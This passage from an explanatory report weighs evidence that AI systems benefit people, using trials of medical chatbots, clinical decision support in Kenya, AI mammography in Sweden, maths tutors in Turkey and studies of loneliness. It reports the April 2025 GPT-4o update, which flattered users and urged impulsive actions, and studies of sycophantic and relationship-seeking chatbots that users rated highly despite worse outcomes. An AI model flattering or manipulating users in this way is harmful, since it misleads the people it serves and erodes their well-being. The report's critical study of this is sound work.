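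The follow-up has to last long enough to show both the benefit and any harm that appears later. Someone also has to look for harms, using a definition the team wrote beforehand, and preferably without knowing which group each person was in. Finally, researchers usually compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if some never used the system. This "intention-to-treat" analysis can understate how much a good system helps the people who use it. But counting only those who chose to use it would bring back the differences between people that randomisation was supposed to even out.

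### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults in 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

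Bean and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in a scenario, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

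When the models worked alone from the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using a model succeeded, then about 47% of the control group did.

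Choosing the right course of action matters more than identifying the illness, since someone who gets to hospital in time doesn't need to know what they have. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the people using the models and the control group. But with 600 responses per group, the margin of error on such a difference is five to six percentage points, so they could have missed a small benefit or harm.

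The transcripts show that the conversations lost information at two points.

| Who named a relevant condition? | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred largely because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark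 room.

The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions, and because they listed fewer conditions, they left out many correct ones.

Exam questions would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave the right answer. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it does not test the two steps where real conversations went wrong.

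Using LLMs to play the patients did not predict the real participants' results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people. Their scores in each scenario also poorly predicted people's scores. Perfect prediction would give a slope of 1 between the two sets of scores. For conditions, the slope was close to zero for GPT-4o and Command R+ and slightly negative for Llama 3, with wide margins of error. For courses of action, it was between 0.20 and 0.33. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

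The trial is strong evidence that a developer can't conclude that a model helps people from what the model knows. It is weaker evidence about health, because nobody in it was ill. Participants earned £2.25 for acting out a scenario, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the trial doesn't show how people with rare ones would fare.

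The models tested are also several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but do not know whether users would do better or the gap would widen. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could plausibly reduce the first loss. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology have since run a larger trial of the same kind. According to its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), it enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Veeva's listing of the trial, and the researchers also planned to compare each participant's answers with that person's first guesses. This comparison should separate what the model adds from what each person already knew.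 Bean and colleagues compared groups, so they could do this only on average.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

A trained clinician might make better use of a model than a member of the public. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya and often have no senior colleague to consult. Half of the officers in the trial had a tool called AI Consult built into their electronic records. GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice they could ignore.

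The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of patients, because an officer could not realistically switch between using the tool and working as if they had never seen it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was "treatment failure" within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew who had used the tool.

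Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

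The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted figures favour the tool. This can happen because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman did worse regardless of the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. Adjusting for this is reasonable and standard, but when the direction of an effect depends on the adjustment, the effect is probably small or the trial is too small to measure it precisely.

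Other results were more favorable. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and clinical officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of better ratings for their diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, an earlier study of 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had found that clinicians who used an almost identical tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

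The notes are a doubtful proxy measure, though, because the software let clinical officers copy parts of its advice into their records. The experts grading the notes may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The researchers found no clear improvement in how clinical officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or identified malnourished children. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

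Clinical officers also left some good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal, and rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4%. Improving how the tool presents its advice might therefore help patients more than improving the model.

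Agweyu and colleagues offer further explanations for the missing effect. Penda already audits its clinics and gives staff regular feedback, which leaves less for software to improve, and 14 days may be too short for some benefits to appear. The low failure rate also made a modest effect hard to detect. The tool may still have been worth having. It cost about $0.04 per patient to run, and antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with it, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance and did not count the full cost of owning the system.

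The trial's publicity emphasised a proxy, clinicians' decisions, over patient outcomes. The university behind part of the work headlined its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and reported in the text below that short-term patient outcomes did not significantly change. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

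### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an AI system that sorts the images first, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marks suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

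The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. These cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. Their rate therefore reflects a woman's interests much more closely than the number of cancers detected, which overdiagnosis can inflate.

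MASAI was a "non-inferiority" trial, designed to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse than the old one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, the AI-supported method passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

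The announcement from *The Lancet*, republished in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), was bolder, stating that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. That figure comes from 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The announcement also reported 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes with AI, 43 compared with 59. A rough confidence interval for that ratio runs from about half as many with AI to 8% more, and Gommers and colleagues present the comparison only as descriptive.

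The raw counts in the announcement raise a harder question.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Because the women were assigned at random to two groups of almost equal size, about as many in each should have had cancer. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but their group had only 11 fewer diagnosed over the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that doctors will find in the control group at a later screening, which would mean that women in the AI group were diagnosed earlier. Others may never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. Chance may also explain part of the gap. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these possibilities.

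The same ambiguity affects the trial's best-known accuracy figure. Sensitivity, here the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. If radiologists with AI had found the extra 76 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338/431). Most of the improvement would therefore remain even if the extra detections had not benefited the women.

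MASAI nevertheless supports a claim of benefit. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the lighter workload did not come with many more false alarms. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence if it accepts the 20% margin. It would have to be more careful if its mammography machines, AI system or radiologists' experience differed from those in the trial. The researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, and two years was too short to learn whether fewer women would die.

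### Mathematics lessons in Turkey

The sharpest conflict between a proxy and an outcome appears in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, a second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, whose instructions included safeguards for learning.

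An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. But when pupils later had to work without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access. Bastani and colleagues think pupils had used it as a "crutch" during practice. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

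Practice scores measured how well pupils did with the software's help, but the school wanted to know what they had learned. Software that gave pupils the answers would produce the highest practice scores without teaching them anything.

GPT Tutor is the more instructive of the two products because it produced by far the larger gain during practice, yet pupils who used it learned only about as much as they would have with textbooks. Removing a harm is worth doing, but to prove benefit, a developer would need to show that pupils learned more than they did with a textbook, or learned the same amount in less time or with less help from a teacher.

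The experiment covered about 15% of the term's curriculum in one subject at one school. It cannot show whether pupils would have learned to use GPT Base more sensibly over a year, or whether the loss would have grown. Current models are also far better at mathematics than GPT-4. They would give fewer wrong answers, but pupils could rely on them more as a result.

### How many medical systems have faced such a test?

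Trials that measure benefit directly are rare even in medicine, which has a longer tradition of them than any other field that uses AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three had a primary outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

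The true number is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and searched for publications automatically, using product and company names. They could have missed trials that universities ran after a device went on sale. But even if they missed nine out of ten, only about 2% of devices would have had a trial that measured patient outcomes. The count includes any such trial, whether or not patients benefited.

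Most of the 34 trials were small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants and another 16 had between 100 and 500. Companies sponsored 32. Only nine reported results by subgroup, and only three did so by race or ethnicity. Many excluded pregnant women, people who did not speak English or people with mental impairments, although doctors may use the devices on these patients.

An earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of a randomised trial for six of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. The two reviews counted different things, so they do not show a trend, but both found very little.

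Language models have attracted far more research, but most of it does not measure benefit directly. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Most used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions. 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples of fewer than 30. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found the evidence "highly uncertain and context-dependent". It calls for preregistered trials in real clinics across several centres, and for a common set of outcomes that puts safety first.

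### People behind the average

A randomised trial compares averages, so it can miss harm to some patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication, and the child may need surgery. This account is compatible with the trial's finding of no significant effect, because a tool can help some patients and harm others. Patients harmed by bad advice are less likely than those who were helped to know it or to appear in a news report.

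The trial's raw failure rates, 22 per 1,000 patients with the tool and 20 without, are consistent with very different effects. Per 1,000 patients, these range from the tool harming 2 and helping nobody to it saving all 20 who would have failed without it and causing failure in 22 others. Outcome data cannot show which is closer to the truth, because no patient was in both groups. Under Ong's principle, a developer would want to know about the 22 possible harms as well as the difference of 2.

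Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing subgroups, as Agweyu and colleagues did for age, sex and the time of the visit, among other things. They found no evidence that the effect varied. But there were only 196 failures in total, so each subgroup had few, and comparing subgroups requires many more people than comparing two whole groups. Researchers can also compare subgroups only by characteristics that were recorded. MASAI did not record ethnicity, for instance, so its data cannot show whether the effect differed between ethnic groups, however many women took part.

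### From one site to another

A trial compares a system with what people had in a particular place. In Kenya, the estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is encouraging, but all 16 share the same management, training and record-keeping software. A rural public clinic without regular audits might gain more from the tool because its staff make more mistakes. It might also gain nothing, because it has no electronic records for the tool to read or no specialist to refer a sick child to.

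A control group can change over time, even in the same place. In 2024, Bean and colleagues' control group mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. If search engines improve, or people become more used to questioning chatbots, repeating the trial with the same models could produce a different result. Developers also update their models much faster than researchers can finish a trial.

A trial can be useful beyond the setting where it was run. The pupils in Turkey and the participants in Britain had different tasks, yet in both cases measuring the software alone, or the software and the user together, gave misleading results. This problem is much more likely to carry over to a new setting than the size of the effect is. A developer who planned to sell a similar tutor in another country would therefore have good reason to test how pupils perform without it.

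### Rare harms

Even a large trial is usually too small to detect a rare harm. For example, 1,000 people would die if a chatbot with 10 million users caused a fatal delay in treatment for 1 user in 10,000.

If an AI system caused one death per 10,000 users, and nothing else could cause such a death, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In a group of 4,693 patients, the size of the group that had AI Consult, the chance would be about 37%, so a trial of that size could easily record no such deaths.

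In reality, people also die of delayed treatment without any help from a chatbot, so the researchers would have to show that deaths were *more* common with it. For a trial that randomises individuals, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Here *p*₀ is the rate of the harm without the system and *p*₁ is the rate with it. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table shows what happens when the system adds 1 case per 10,000 people to different background rates.

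| Rate without the system | Rate with the system | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 100 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 | about 15.6 million |

The extra harm is the same in every row, but it is harder to detect when the same kind of harm is more common for other reasons. Randomising clinicians instead of patients would require even more people. With the design effect of 1.5 that Agweyu and colleagues assumed, the number in the first row would rise to about 350,000 people per group, or 700,000 in total. MASAI, one of the largest trials of medical AI so far, had about 53,000.

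The formula also explains why the Kenyan trial was inconclusive about benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Under their own assumptions about clustering and dropout, they would have needed roughly 36,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, about the size of the effect they estimated. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it, partly because of the cost.

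Few developers could run a trial of 700,000 people, so most have to look for rare harms after release. The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices, and these reports lead to action. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% had recalls, almost half of them within a year of clearance. But a database of reports has no control group, so it works best for harms unusual enough that someone suspects the device. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion and he dies at home, his doctor may record a heart attack and never learn that he had asked the chatbot.

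## Can benefit be shown for a general-purpose model?

A developer can show that a general-purpose model helps a stated group of people with a stated task, and can measure how access to the model changes a few aspects of users' lives. No existing method shows that such a model benefits everyone it affects. Ong's principle depends on software having a set purpose, such as reading emotions in a job interview, but users choose what to use a chatbot like ChatGPT for.

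*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) cites estimates that over a billion people use generative AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the largest uses were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). No single outcome measures benefit across all these uses, and the same version of a model can succeed at one and fail at another. Clinical officers in Nairobi wrote better notes with GPT-4o, but it did not measurably help members of the British public decide what to do about symptoms.

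A general-purpose model's average effect on its users would depend on how many people use it for each purpose. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users look things up and gain 1 unit of well-being each, while 20% use it for company and lose 3 units each. The average user gains 0.2 units (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If the share who use it for company rises to 30%, the average user loses 0.2 units, although the model has not changed. *Beyond Frequency* found a hint of such differences between uses among Chinese university students. How often they used generative AI had no association with depressive symptoms, but students who used it for searching or translation had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company, writing or programming had slightly more. The associations were tiny, and students with more symptoms may have chosen to use AI for different purposes.

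The developer often does not know what the model is used for either. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI is both Developer and Operator of ChatGPT, in Ong's terms, so it at least has the conversations, but a conversation about whether to leave a husband rarely includes what happened afterwards.

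Models also change faster than researchers can test them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that rate, a trial that followed people for two years, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, would outlast about ten versions.

### Customer demand

People keep using these products, which developers can reasonably treat as some evidence of benefit. Users know what they wanted, can often see whether they got it, and can easily leave. Their choices also cover millions of uses that no researcher could list.

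In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) support this argument with a dollar estimate. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 for the month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a benefit of $172 billion a year, far more than the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were estimated to spend on such tools in 2025.

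Half of users would accept about $11, much less than the average of $124.50. The average treats anyone who would refuse $500 as if they would accept exactly that, so if these people make up 12% of users, as they did of respondents, they contribute about $60 of it. The true average could be higher, because some of them might refuse $1,000. But no money changed hands, and people may answer differently when it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is not a full welfare analysis, and they leave out effects such as digital addiction and loss of expertise.

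Habit is one reason people might pay for something that does them little good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some got versions designed to build a relationship with them, and others got versions designed to avoid it. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Participants nevertheless became more attached to these versions and were sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health after four weeks.

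Users can also misjudge what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one, and one that challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot was the first choice of 54.6%. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral chatbot's users did, but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. Still, a developer who relied on choices or ratings would have picked the version with the worse outcome.

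Demand also leaves out people who are not customers. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that when someone spends time with an AI companion instead of family or friends, those people lose company too. Demand doesn't reflect their loss, because nobody asks them what they would pay to have that company back.

Demand is better evidence of benefit for some uses than for others. Someone who returns every week for help with spreadsheet formulas is probably getting formulas that work, and nobody else is obviously worse off. Demand is much weaker evidence when the results take a long time to appear, when the product changes what people want, or when its use harms other people.

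### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI learned how misleading approval can be. By its own account, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

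OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares them with the rest, and those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

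In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately but combined badly. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

An A/B test has much the same design as a randomised trial, and OpenAI had plenty of people to include. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million users a week. But the A/B tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which could show that people liked the update, not that it was good for them. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings in training, so good ratings in the test partly confirmed that the training had worked as designed.

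OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. This is an improvement, but it mainly protects users against problems somebody has thought to look for.

### Output and time saved

Another substitute for measuring benefit is counting what people produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three successive kinds of tool: one that completes lines of code, one that works alongside the programmer, and one that works alone.

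| What programmers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times (+150%) |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times (+30%) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, is

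*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is finished output, *X* is code and *H* is human effort, all starting at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to no more than 1.26.

More releases do not necessarily benefit anyone either. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

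*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company came close in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level after adjusting for changes that affected everyone. The developers chose when to start using AI, so it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused.

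Each code reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality held up, at least in the short run. He and colleagues call throughput "only a proxy" for productivity. It is an even weaker proxy for benefit to the businesses that use the company's software, and the study did not measure their experience.

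Researchers can also ask people how much time AI saves them, but saving time does not guarantee a better result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes scientists handing jobs such as searching the literature and writing grant proposals to AI agents, which finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. A biologist might save a day a week this way and spend it thinking of new hypotheses. If the laboratory cannot run experiments any faster, the extra day will produce more untested hypotheses but no more tested results, let alone a treatment for a patient.

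People can also be wrong about how much time they save. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes an early-2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved much since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution than the slowdown, because faster tools do not make people better at timing themselves.

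### Evidence for each use

The most direct solution is to return to Ong's assumption and test one purpose at a time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests coping strategies to college students. The researchers could specify who the app was for, what it should improve and what to measure. A positive result in such a trial would support a claim about that app and those students, but not about ChatGPT, even if the app used the same underlying model, because the instructions, activities and users would differ.

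A developer cannot run a trial for every use, so it has to choose which ones to test. The number of people involved and the seriousness of a mistake are better guides than what the developer intended. About a third of the UK participants surveyed by Kirk and colleagues said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and most of these had used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. A developer that tested only coding and office work would miss these users.

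### Random holdout groups

A developer could measure the overall effect of access by withholding a product or an update from a random group of users and comparing their lives with those of other users. The developer wouldn't need to list the product's uses, because the comparison includes whatever people do with it.

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in mid-2026. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The 14-day group's mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the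 results suggest that even practical use can replace some human contact.

The evidence is fairly weak. A *p*-value of 0.03 leaves some room for chance. In the one-day group, 26% did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results. The study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most. Participants may also have lost benefits that the surveys did not record, such as better work in the same number of hours.

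A large developer could do this far more precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups on a single survey, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. That is about 1,570 people for a difference of 0.1 and 39,000 for 0.02, both tiny fractions of ChatGPT's users.

The harder problem is keeping the comparison group free of AI's effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, so many people who lost access to one would switch to another. The developer would then learn whether its product was better than its rivals', rather than whether people were better off with AI. Holdouts also don't measure effects that spread to people without access. If everyone else in an office asks AI questions instead of asking each other, an employee without it may be as lonely as the rest.

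### Staged release

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if something goes wrong. Suppose an update seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 in its first week. With 500 million users, an immediate full release would harm 50,000 people, while a release to 1% of users would harm 500. If the developer chose the 1% at random, it could also compare them with everyone else.

Monitoring a release works best for harms that appear quickly and leave a trace in the product, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. A week of monitoring would not reveal that users were gradually seeing less of their friends. The developer also needs to decide in advance what would stop the release, because enthusiastic ratings make it easy to dismiss a few uneasy testers.

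### Studies over months

To detect slow effects, researchers have to follow the same people for much longer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Users who engaged more also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the association.

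Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. However, they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use came before or after the loss of company. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, and the researchers could not tell how Character.AI had changed its models between the surveys.

In a study that Hedrih describes, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times in a year, so they could examine the order of events. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more for this tended to feel more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found only the first link. They call their analyses exploratory.

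Such studies can reveal slow changes and suggest which users to worry about, but something else in people's lives may cause both the chatbot use and the isolation. Experiments can rule this out, but the ones run so far have been short. Developers could combine the two methods by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on a different version for a year and surveying both groups regularly. With consent, they could also survey some of the people those users live with.

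### From one version to the next

Developers update general-purpose models so often that even a perfect trial would soon describe a model few people still used. It would be impractical to run a new trial for every update, but the evidence would become meaningless if developers assumed that the old result held after every update. A developer therefore needs to set rules in advance for when a trial's result still applies to an updated model.

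Evaluations should record which model version each person used. The data from He and colleagues covered three major model releases but did not include this information, so they could compare only the periods before and after each release. Evaluations should also test each finished update as a whole, since OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial individually.

A developer should compare new versions with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. Suppose it accepts any update that is no more than 2% worse than its predecessor on some measure of benefit. After five updates, the product could be almost 10% worse than the version in the original trial (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), even though every update passed.

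Evidence might last longer if trials tested a trait that many models share, as Kirk and colleagues did. They used a "steering vector", an adjustment to a model's internal calculations, to make one model more or less relationship-seeking by measured amounts, which let them plot how attachment and enjoyment changed with the strength of the trait. They also scored 100 other models for the trait. The typical model released in 2025 was moderately relationship-seeking, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 was their original model and 1 was the strongest setting. A developer could score a new model in an afternoon and use the curve to predict how attached people would become to it.

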